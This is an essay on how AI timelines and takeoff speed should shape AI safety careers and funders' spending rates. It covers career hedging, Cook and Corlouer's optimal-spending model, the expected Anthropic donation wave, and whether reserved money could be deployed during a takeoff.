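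The answer reverses if early work counts for more than 1.2 times as much as later work. The threefold figure comes from a crude reuse of an internal survey about a slightly different question and, according to the essay, may be totally wrong. The model therefore gives the person considering the degree no firm answer, but it does show that the number to think hardest about is the value of early work relative to later work.

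According to *Policy career planning*, an essay from August 2026, most of a policy career's impact is likely to come in a few short, unpredictable periods, like the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in March 2020. Some of the people who mattered most then had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly. The essay recommends doing useful work now while maintaining the contacts and flexibility to act when such a period begins, and it advises against six-year doctorates. This approach is a hedge because it suits both a sudden takeoff and the crises of a gradual one. The essay also reports that many people have gone from knowing very little about a narrow policy topic to being a leading expert on it within 12 months, but it doesn't say how many others tried and failed.

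### Is it easier to switch from short-term to long-term work?

Delaney thinks it is easier to start with short timelines and move to longer ones than the reverse. Greenblatt agrees in a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, expecting work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI comes late.

The claim seems even stronger for takeoff speed. A person who prepared for a sudden takeoff but gets a gradual one has years to retrain. A doctoral student in a nine-month takeoff might need three months to find a useful job, leaving six months to work in it. But Delaney makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes many years and can't be rushed at the end. Someone who starts building a professional network five years late may never catch up.

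On the first forecast in the three-plan example, sprinting is worth 2.6 units and investing 4.0. If switching helped only the sprinter, and only in a gradual takeoff, sprinting would be the better choice if the sprinter could do at least 5.7 of the investor's 8 units in that scenario. A late start would then have to preserve about 70% of the value of an early one, which is demanding for a career that depends on seniority.

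Evidence from ordinary science is indirect. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists changed topics less often than others in the first 12 years of their careers, and more often later. Switching may make beginners less productive. The study suggests that beginners may also leave topics when their work is going badly. The study doesn't compare moves from short-term to long-term work with moves in the other direction.

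Whether a choice can be undone probably matters more than which takeoff it was meant for. A programmer who spends two years on monitoring tools at a lab gains skills that would also be useful in a gradual takeoff. Someone who leaves university, spends all their savings or publicly predicts a catastrophe by 2028 may find it much harder to recover. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises against statements that would discredit their speakers if AI took longer than expected. Among long-term plans, *Timelines to what?* points out that a master's degree is useful across a range of later dates, while research aimed at distant AI depends on guesses about what the technology will look like.

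### If everyone follows the same forecast

Kidd considers what would happen if everyone in the field used the procedure. Suppose 100 newcomers with the payoffs in the three-plan example all accept the first forecast. Each finds that investing is best, so none of them can help if a sudden takeoff comes. If a respected forecasting group then publishes the second forecast, all 100 newcomers have reason to abandon their training at once.

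Assume, as in earlier examples, that the good done in each takeoff scenario grows with the square root of the total effort useful in it. Under the first forecast, the 100 newcomers could divide themselves as follows.

| Division of 100 people | Expected good |
|---|---|
| All sprint | 15.4 |
| All invest | 16.5 |
| All hedge | 18.1 |
| 27 sprint and 73 invest | 18.3 |
| 53 hedge and 47 invest | 18.5 |

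Investing is the best choice for one person acting alone but a poor one if all 100 people make it. A group made up only of specialists does almost as well as one that includes hedgers, and it does better if the people in each specialty are well suited to it. For example, the total rises to 20.3 if the 27 sprinters are lab researchers who each do 12 units of work in a sudden takeoff.

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* describes choosing the best action while assuming everyone else's choices are fixed as "single-player" thinking. It recommends asking how job seekers would ideally be divided among the available roles, then moving the actual division closer to that. In practice, this means being more willing to specialize, spreading out more and paying attention to comparative advantage. Some people in the field compare its careers to an index fund, in which unusual choices can raise the overall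 return even though many fail.

To follow this advice, people need to know what others are doing. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes towards different timelines, and a similar count for takeoff speeds would help people find gaps. Without such a count, even the direction of the imbalance is unclear. Ord suspects that the field leans too far towards early AI, while *Timelines to what?* doubts that the field's current division of effort is far from the one the paper's calculation implies. Even when a gap is visible, students who have all just started doctorates can't fill it without leaving their programmes. One reader of Kidd's post worried that if everyone chose a doctorate, the field would meanwhile produce less research for the wider machine-learning community to engage with.

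### The personal cost of a bet that fails

Unlike an investor in an index fund, who owns a little of everything, each person in the field has to live with a single result. In *How do I plan my life*, an undergraduate due to finish in 2028 was seriously considering dropping out because of AI forecasts. A student who drops out may spend decades without a degree if takeoff is gradual. 80,000 Hours reports that US college graduates earn around 50% more than people who finished only high school, though researchers disagree about how much of the difference comes from skills. A student who stays and is overtaken by a sudden takeoff loses the chance to help, but has not given up the degree.

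An individual's caution about such personal risks is easier to defend than a donor's caution about how much good a grant will do, because the individual suffers if the risk goes badly. Funders who want more people to prepare for a sudden takeoff could take on part of that risk, for example by paying for a year away from university with a guaranteed place to return to, or by giving people enough savings to retrain.

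Motivation matters too. Another reader of Kidd's post imagines someone who would have eight times as much impact if AGI came late but thinks early arrival is seven times as likely. Preparing for late arrival would then have only about 14% more expected impact. The reader thinks that spending years preparing for a future one doesn't expect could be demoralizing enough to outweigh that advantage.

### What 80,000 Hours and Benjamin Todd advise

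In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios: AI that automates AI research within a couple of years, the same development in the early 2030s, and a plateau that could last several decades. Todd said most people shouldn't act as if only the next three years matter. Their ability to help rises over time, while the leverage of working on AI falls as more people do it. Weighing these considerations, Todd suggested planning for a date somewhat later than the shortest scenario implies.

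Todd places the best year for a person's impact where the two curves cross. More precisely, ignoring differences in how likely each year is to matter, it comes when ability stops growing fast enough to make up for the fall in leverage. If leverage falls by 30% a year, another year of preparation is worthwhile only if it raises ability by more than 43%. Todd guesses that ten years of working up through government could make a new graduate 10 or even 100 times as able to help. At that rate, leverage would by then have fallen to about 3% of its starting level, so a tenfold gain in ability would leave the graduate with about a quarter of their original impact, and a hundredfold gain with nearly three times as much.

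80,000 Hours is a large source of career advice for this field, so giving everyone the same recommendation could cause crowding. Todd's advice partly avoids this because it varies by career stage. Younger people should generally aim for the middle scenario, while established people, who have less to gain from more training, can concentrate on the short one. The organization's own strategy is less balanced. When it shifted its focus towards AGI in 2025, it said that the choice might not work out and that other people's circumstances might call for something different.

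Todd also says that people have moved into work on AI risk within months. The usual route described in the 80,000 Hours interview starts with a crash course on the field, then conversations with people at organizations that might be hiring, applications for jobs and fellowships, and a small project to show employers. Someone who intends to stay in another career unless takeoff looks sudden could do the course, the conversations and the project now. Otherwise, in a nine-month takeoff, three months of preparation would take up a third of the time left to help.

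## How quickly funders should spend

Unlike working time, money can be saved for later years. Invested at 8.5% a year, it more than doubles in ten years and can then pay for more research. But research takes time, and a safety method that a lab needs in 2028 is of little use if it isn't ready until 2032. The share of its capital that a funder should spend each year therefore depends on when it expects advanced AI and on what money will still be able to buy once a takeoff has begun.

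### The case for patience

*Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) presents the economist Philip Trammell's case for waiting decades or even centuries before giving money away. Money invested at 7% a year, roughly the average return on US shares over the past hundred years, doubles every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a century. Later donors will also know more, just as we know that bed nets prevent malaria, which nobody could have known two hundred years ago. And because the future may be very long, today is unlikely to be the moment when money can do the most good.

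Many of the objections are about long waits, during which a war could destroy the fund, its trustees could drift from its purpose, or people might become too rich to need it. Near-term AI raises a different problem, because the pivotal moment may come before the fund has had time to grow much. Trammell thought that even COVID-19 was probably not worth a patient donor's money, since most of its damage would fall within a few years and governments were willing to pay. Patient donors should save for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, and an AI takeoff could easily be one. But a donor who expects takeoff in two years would earn less than 15% by investing until then at 7% a year.

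*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a more recent restatement, concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively recommends spending over saving, whether people think the best chance to shape the far future is close or distant. It is slightly more favourable to saving for people who think that chance is close, perhaps because those who expect a crisis soon have more use for ready cash.

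Funders also have to consider each other's timing. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, analyses donors who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, only the impatient donors spend early and only the patient ones spend late. The impatient donors have an advantage because they can spend everything at once and leave the others to pay for later years. Something similar could happen among funders who disagree about timelines. One that expects AI in 2028 would spend now and one that expects it in 2040 would save, even if each, as the only funder, would have spent some money now and saved the rest.

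### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens built a small model to check whether short timelines call for faster spending. In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. If the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives, and the good that the remaining money does is proportional to its logarithm. If not, everyone dies and the money is worthless.

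The model has six inputs: starting capital, the return on investments, the median amount of research needed, the uncertainty in that amount, the median arrival date of AGI, and the uncertainty in that date. If the median arrival date is around 2050, the best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, then spend about 30% of capital per decade, or 3% a year, once the median is within a few decades. If AGI hasn't arrived by the median date, spending should then fall. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that. If it is a hundred years away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years.

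These rates are low partly because money left over after AGI has value in the model. In an earlier version where it had none, the optimal share to spend each decade was much larger. That version may be a better guide for a fund that exists only to prevent an AI catastrophe. Dickens also assumes that money buys research instantly at any scale. The funder in the model decides only once a decade, so a nine-month takeoff and a nine-year one can both happen between two decisions.

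### Money, research and influence over time

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model of a single funder that controls all the money set aside for AI safety. It tracks three stocks: money (M), research (R) and influence over AI development (I). Research includes trained researchers and safe AI models as well as published knowledge. If x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence, then with their preferred inputs the stocks change at these rates:

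- money: dM/dt = rM − x − y
- research: dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R
- influence: dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here r is the growth rate of money, which starts at 20% a year and falls to 8.5%. The powers of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending represent diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget produces only 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget only 15% more new influence. Research loses 3% of its value each year as AI changes. Influence fades much faster, halving in under three years, but existing influence makes it easier to gain more. The factor c falls over time as more groups compete to influence AI companies.

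Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, in which plenty of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. The chance of success if AGI arrives at time t follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

As in the logistic model that Delaney mentions, extra preparation helps most in the steep middle part of the curve. Since nobody knows the arrival date, the funder uses a probability distribution, p(t), and chooses its spending to maximize

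U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt.

The last factor reduces the weight of later success by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work pointless.

Cook and Corlouer solve this with optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole path of decisions at once. It gives each stock a "shadow price", the amount by which one more unit at a given moment would raise U. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar kept invested are all worth the same. For research, this means

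price of money = price of research × 0.3x^(−0.7).

The funder knows its stocks today, and it knows that any research and influence left over at the end of the period will be worthless. A computer searches for a spending path that meets both conditions. The search can stop at a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall, so the published schedules may not be optimal.

### From 5% to 35% a year

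Cook and Corlouer concluded that the field should spend at least 5% of its capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that it was then spending at most 3%. The table gives their recommended yearly spending for 2022–2030. The figures in brackets are the relative gain in U over spending a constant 4% a year, which they chose as a generous estimate of what the field would otherwise spend.

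| Chance of success if AGI came in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| 10% (medium) | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (12%) | 6–8% (6%) | 5–9% (2%) |

The last row has ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places. In their discussion, they also put the gain in the middle case at about 30%, twice the figure in their table.

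The bottom row has both the highest and the lowest rates because of the S-shaped curve. If safety is hard and AGI is decades away, a funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is likely by 2030, there isn't time to save that much. For the same reason, richer funders should spend a larger share of their money. With ten times the field's 2022 capital, the best spending rate is much higher and U roughly doubles, from 0.32 to 0.67.

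In this model, saving for a late arrival while expecting an early one is rarely a good plan. It makes sense mainly when success is very unlikely now but achievable after a few decades of preparation, and when influence either stays affordable or matters little.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes choosing values for some of them. A later simulation therefore drew most of the values at random from a range. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulation used few samples, but it suggests that a funder unsure of most of the inputs should spend much less than 35%.

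### Does a fire alarm favour saving?

The main results assume no clear warning of AGI. Cook and Corlouer also consider a fire alarm, from which the funder in their model learns exactly when AGI will arrive. If the alarm comes six months before AGI and the funder spends 10% of its money in that time, U is 36% higher than without an alarm. With a year's warning and 20% of the money spent, U is 56% higher. These are relative gains, so the six-month warning would raise a 30% chance of success to about 41%.

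Cook and Corlouer found that expecting a warning makes it better for a funder to spend more now. Their inputs suggest why. Doubling the money spent after the warning increases the research done then by only 3.5%, because there is little time and outsiders may lack access to the most advanced AI. Doubling the research completed beforehand increases the research done after the warning by 23%, because the few people able to help have more to build on. And if a funder can use only 10% of its capital in an emergency, each dollar saved adds only ten cents to the emergency budget.

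The result probably reverses if spending after the alarm has better returns. In the later simulation, emergency spending has the same returns as ordinary spending, and Cook and Corlouer expect that the best spending rate would be higher without the alarm. Cook has also said that the spending rates in the main results are probably too high if there will be many good ways to spend money after an alarm. So the chance of an alarm is a reason to save only if money can still achieve a lot afterward.

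Trammell thought the model was broadly on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but that its mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One mistake is that the productivity of research after the alarm, relative to before it, depends on the units in which money is measured. The model represents poor returns after the alarm by lowering the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. Leaving aside the effect of earlier research, spending $800 million a year, measured in millions, produces 800^0.3 = 7.4 units of research a year before the alarm and 800^0.05 = 1.4 after it, which makes emergency research about a fifth as productive as ordinary research. Measured in billions, the same spending produces 0.94 units before and 0.99 after, which makes emergency research slightly more productive.

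Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm and that the model counts money in millions, so a lower exponent does reduce returns as intended. A future version would keep the same exponent and multiply the result by a constant. This answers the objection for the table above, and the later simulation avoids the problem because it uses the same returns before and after the alarm. But the 36% and 56% figures still depend on counting money in millions.

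Trammell's other main objection was to treating the field as one actor. A funder that controls only part of the budget has to consider how others will respond, so the problem becomes a game like the one between patient and impatient donors. Cook agreed this was a fair point but thought one big actor was a good enough approximation because AI safety funders share a goal. But these funders may disagree about when AI will arrive, which would give each a reason to offset the others' timing.

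The model also assumes an endless supply of projects, each only slightly worse than the last. One reader suspected that spending much faster would do harm, for instance by giving the field a reputation for waste, and that funders might already be supporting every worthwhile project.

### Which 2022 inputs are out of date?

As of December 2026, several of the model's inputs have changed a lot. The last column of the table below shows how each change affects the best spending rate today, judging by how the model responds to its inputs.

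| Input | Assumption in 2022 | Situation in December 2026 | Effect on spending now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | Median of 2040 in the middle case | Several forecasts between 2027 and the early 2030s | Faster |
| Capital for AI safety | $4 billion | One large fortune gone, but much more expected from Anthropic shareholders | Probably faster |
| Growth of that capital | Steady, in proportion to what the field already has | A large, sudden inflow from new donors | Faster |
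| Returns after a fire alarm | Very low | AI can do much more of the research | Slower |
| Research by outsiders | None counted | More work by companies and governments | Unclear |

The arrival date has probably changed most. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Lifland and colleagues based their November forecast of 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher partly on an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Such forecasts are sensitive to their assumptions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Project's simulation could move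 the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. But even 2032 is closer today than 2030 was when Cook and Corlouer wrote, so the 2030 column is the most relevant part of their table, and perhaps too cautious.

The estimate of capital relied partly on the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried and was out of date almost at once, because his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Without that fortune, the same method gives about $2.3 billion. In the model, a field with less money should save more, so the lower figure would have reduced the best spending rate for 2023. The money now expected from Anthropic's shareholders has the opposite effect.

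The field's spending has also sped up. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. That would be a quarter of the $4 billion in capital that Cook and Corlouer assumed for the whole field. The true share is probably smaller, because the capital has grown and some of the grants cover several years. Still, the claim that the field spends at most 3% of its capital a year now needs a new estimate to support it.

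### Kaufman's case for giving before the wave

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, a donor who also runs a biosecurity project, gave a different reason to spend early. Many Anthropic employees share the outlook of effective altruism and might soon be rich. If they were about to give large sums, money would be scarcer before their donations arrived than after.

Kaufman imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or give half each year. Giving the second $100,000 now would increase this year's budget by 9%, while giving it next year would increase that year's budget by only 1%. If returns to the charity's funding are logarithmic, waiting is better only if the donor's investments grow faster than that funding. When funding is about to rise tenfold, a dollar given now is worth more than eight times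 as much as a dollar invested at a 20% return and given next year.

Organizations need time to grow, so Kaufman particularly favours gifts that prepare them to use more money later. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding for the same reason. It is planning for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, though it doesn't know how much will come or when, and it hopes a larger field will be able to use the money well.

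One reader doubted that the rise could be so steep. Funding from the effective altruism community was about $900 million a year, so a tenfold increase would mean $9 billion, or 3% of the $300 billion valuation then under discussion for Anthropic. But $9 billion would be only 0.6% of the $1.5 trillion valuation at Anthropic's November 2026 share sale. The reader's stronger objection was that large funders who expect the rise can bring their own spending forward until a dollar does about as much good this year as next. Coefficient Giving's rapid expansion has some of this effect. In Kaufman's example, if other donors' giving this year rose from $1 million to $3 million, a dollar given now would be worth 2.8 times as much as one given next year, instead of more than eight times.

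The argument is also weaker for projects that the new donors are unlikely to support. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic's wealth probably won't help campaigns to pause AI development, so a donor who cares most about those campaigns has less reason to expect that money for them will soon be plentiful.

### Will the wave arrive before takeoff?

Kaufman's argument depends on the new money arriving while it can still help. The first step, Anthropic's initial public offering, came earlier than forecast. When Kaufman wrote, a prediction market's median date for the offering was June 2027, but Anthropic (2026) priced its shares on 18 November 2026.

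The shareholders can't give most of this wealth away yet. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that most of them face restrictions on sales for up to 180 days, which would end by mid-May 2027. The company's founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of their shares. Even then, donors can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax benefit but sets no deadline for passing the money to charities. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic has not said when its own charitable fund will start paying out. The total amount of donations is also hard to predict, because the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later.

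AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes opposing expectations about donations after the IPO. The head of Daffy, which manages charitable accounts for Anthropic employees, thinks this generation will give quickly. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit connects donors with scientific projects, says "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and doesn't happen automatically.

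If a nine-month takeoff began in January 2027, it could be half over before most employees were free to give, and finished before the last restrictions on the founders ended. If it began in October 2027, the first donations could arrive about five months before it started. That might be enough time to pay for computing power or expand an existing team, but not to train many new researchers through programmes like MATS. If AI research isn't almost fully automated until about 2032, the date in METR's title, funders would have several years to turn the donations into working organizations.

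Funders still have a reason to spend now if the wave of donations comes late, but it is a different reason. If the donations come before takeoff, money is scarcer today than it will be later. If a fast takeoff comes first, today's money is nearly all the field will have, and most of it has to pay for work that is ready when takeoff begins. Saving looks better if the donations never arrive and takeoff is far off or slow.

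In that last case, organizations that grow in expectation of more money could also be left with staff they can't pay if Anthropic's share price collapses or its employees prefer other causes. FTX's collapse showed how quickly promised money can disappear. Funders can reduce the risk by paying for new posts two or three years in advance, although this leaves less money for other grants.

### How takeoff speed enters the decision

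All these models are mainly about when AGI arrives. In Cook and Corlouer's main results, AGI arrives on a single day, and the field's preparedness that day determines the outcome. Their table omits two ways that takeoff speed can matter.

One is the deadline, which, as with a career, is when safety work stops being useful rather than when takeoff starts. A nine-year takeoff beginning in January 2028 would end about ten years after December 2026, somewhat further away than 2030 was for Cook and Corlouer. A nine-month takeoff with the same start date would end less than two years after December 2026, sooner than the median in any of their cases. Two funders who agree on when takeoff will start can therefore have good reason to spend at very different rates if they disagree about how long it will last.

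The other is what money can do after takeoff starts. In the model, this depends on the length of the fire alarm, the share of capital a funder can spend during it, and the returns to that spending. Cook and Corlouer suggest representing a slow takeoff by raising the returns, since researchers would have highly capable AI tools. But they based the length of the alarm on the lead a careful lab might have over a careless one, which they guessed was half a year, with a range from one month to two years. A nine-year takeoff is well outside that range.

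A simpler calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a funder has 100 units of money, and whatever it saves will grow by 20% before takeoff begins. Good done before and during takeoff each rises with the square root of spending. Money spent during a slow takeoff does as much good as the same amount spent beforehand, but in a fast takeoff it does only a tenth as much, because there is little time to use it. If E is early spending and L is the amount saved, the funder should maximize

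√E + v√(1.2L), with E + L = 100,

where v is the expected value of late spending compared with the same amount of early spending. The best ratio of L to E is 1.2v². With a 30% credence in fast takeoff, v is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.73, so the funder should save 39 units. With a 70% credence in fast takeoff, v falls to 0.37 and the funder should save 14. The arrival date is the same in both cases.

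The expected wave of donations could matter even more. Suppose new donors will spend 100 units during a slow takeoff but can't donate in time for a fast one. A funder with a 30% credence in fast takeoff should then save only about 3 units instead of 39, because the new donors will pay for most of the work it was saving for. If they instead give to other causes or don't spend the money, the funder should have saved the 39 units.

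## What money held in reserve could buy during a takeoff

A funder that saves money for a takeoff gets nothing from it unless four conditions hold. The funder has to recognize that a takeoff has begun, its assets have to be liquid (easy to turn into cash), someone has to direct the money to recipients in time, and there has to be something useful to buy. A reserve is therefore an option that may expire unused. Its value for each dollar held back is roughly

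chance of recognition × share the funder can deploy × effectiveness relative to a dollar spent now × growth.

Liquidity and the speed of grantmaking affect the deployable share. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of recognition is 0.6, the deployable share is 0.3, late money does twice as much good as money spent now, and the reserve grows by half before takeoff. The product is 0.6 × 0.3 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.54, so the funder should spend the dollar now. If it could deploy 0.7 of the reserve, the product would be 1.26 and it should hold the dollar.

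This assumes that a takeoff will come, that reserve money left unspent during it does no good, and that the funder never releases the reserve by mistake. It also concerns only the next dollar, so a funder facing diminishing returns might spend some money and hold some. The second assumption matters a good deal, because in the 0.54 case holding would break even if unspent money could still do about 37% as much good per dollar as money spent today.

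A low deployable share suits a nine-month takeoff, and a high one suits a takeoff lasting years. If the two scenarios are otherwise the same, a funder with 30% credence in a fast takeoff values the reserved dollar at 1.04 and should keep it, though the margin is narrow. Above 36% credence, the funder should spend it. Better recognition can't make up for slow deployment here, because with a deployable share of 0.3, even certain recognition raises the product only to 0.9.

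### Would a funder outside the labs notice?

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

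Funders can't check that conclusion for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Funders might not have been able to settle the matter even with that evidence, since METR found several plausible interpretations of much of it.

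A lab's own reports are a weaker signal. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. By then, a nine-month takeoff that began in mid-July would have been two fifths over.

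Public signals arrive sooner but are harder to interpret. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd points out that total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, because Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Even if the two companies grew at steady rates of tenfold and 3.5-fold a year, total growth would rise from 4.8-fold to about eightfold as Anthropic's share of revenue rose from 20% to 70%. 80,000 Hours' *It's Crunch Time*, an interview with Cotra, adds repeated surveys of expert forecasters and the adoption of AI by governments and safety organizations as signals, though adoption would probably lag behind a sudden takeoff.

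People who read the same evidence may disagree about whether to act. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a naive extrapolation of METR's findings to mean that full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself in a continuing loop) may be less than a year away. A more cautious reader could point out that METR's benchmark estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. A funder that waits for such readers to agree will probably release its money late.

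### Can the funder get at its money?

Much of the wealth that might pay for safety work during a takeoff is in AI company shares. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimated that $40 billion a year in funding depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, but most of its shareholders still face restrictions on selling. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in nescio13's *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (2026), expects the charitable money to arrive "in a staggered way over the next year". A takeoff in early 2027 could therefore come when donors have valuable shares but little cash.

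Shares can also lose value before anyone sells them. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading labs are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. In the 1.26 case, a 10% chance of an 80% fall in the reserve's value lowers the product to about 1.16, so holding is still worthwhile.

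Keeping the whole reserve in cash would remove this risk, but the reserve would not grow. The product would then fall to 0.84, and the funder should spend the money now. It may be better to keep in cash only what the funder would want to pay out in the first few weeks, and to arrange loans against the rest.

### Who could give it away in time?

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, wrote in May 2026 that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Most of this money was held up because very few advisers could find and vet projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

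A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026, without much confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. If each grantmaker handled $100 million a year, a funder would need about 133 of them to give away $10 billion during a nine-month takeoff, more than twice the top of that range. If each handled $30 million a year, it would need about 444.

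The blogger Scott Alexander found the shortage hard to understand. He named five organizations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could use an extra $10 million well. He also cited the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people with experience of the community as temporary grantmakers. They investigate for a month or two, then direct millions of dollars, largely on the basis that an organization seems good and short of money. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

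Muehlhauser replied that a good organization can have a funding gap because it wants money from other donors, because its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because it is waiting for staff to investigate an expansion. Coefficient Giving also can't go back every few months to recheck each grantee's claim that it could use more money. The new staff would probably spend most of their time working out what is missing and recruiting founders rather than answering applications.

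Alexander's method of topping up known groups suits an emergency better than it suits ordinary grantmaking. Nobody can found many organizations during a nine-month takeoff, and a funder that expects its money to lose its use within months should accept a lower bar for grants. The method lets a funder spend the first few hundred million dollars quickly, but it leaves most of a large reserve unspent. Five gifts of $10 million come to only 0.5% of a $10 billion reserve.

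Coefficient Giving has shown that a large funder can speed up. It approved $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building. Nine months at that rate would come to about $3.2 billion. Some of these commitments pay for several years of work, so recipients would spend much less than that within the nine months.

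### Would AI labour make late money useful?

The main argument for a large reserve is that a funder will be able to hire AI systems. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about research in progress, MacAskill and Davidson expect AI that can fully substitute for people to remove the hiring bottleneck that slows growing organizations today. They also think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold first, and that donors who adapt faster than large institutions will find bargains as prices shift. They conclude that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, a takeoff driven by AI improving AI, though they think the argument is much weaker for small donors.

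*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and proposes 30–50% instead. One reason is that other donors hold the same shares. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of the year's funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will have grown tenfold too, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. This is a stronger version of Kaufman's argument, and it depends just as much on other donors actually giving.

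AI labour may also cost more during a takeoff, because labs would need the chips that run it to improve their own systems. A lab that expected to pull ahead of its rivals could outbid a charity. If a reserve grew by half while the price of computing tripled, the reserve would buy half as much computing as before.

Access could be a harder limit than price if labs withhold their best models, as Resolution expects, or restrict who can use them for research on dangerous behaviour. A reader of *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, an essay by a member of the safety organization Apollo Research, asked what an outside group could offer that a lab's own team, with the strongest models and plenty of compute, could not. An outside group could offer independence, but that helps only if the lab lets the group use a good enough model.

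Buyers also need to know whether the AI's work is good. Manifund objects that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. The proposal for $100 million grants seeks work with measurable results, such as monitoring AI agents or automatically searching for situations where a model behaves very badly. Even there, a reader worried that a team could raise its count of problems found without making a dangerous model much easier to detect. The essay calls automated conceptual research the most valuable goal but reports that current models struggle with it. In a takeoff, spending would therefore scale most easily on work that people, or AI systems they already trust, can check with little effort.

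Suppose AI labour makes each dollar five times as effective, but the price of that labour triples and only 60% of its output is reliable enough to use. Relative effectiveness is then 5 ÷ 3 × 0.6 = 1, instead of the 2 assumed earlier. Even with a deployable share of 0.7, the product falls to 0.63 and the funder should spend now.

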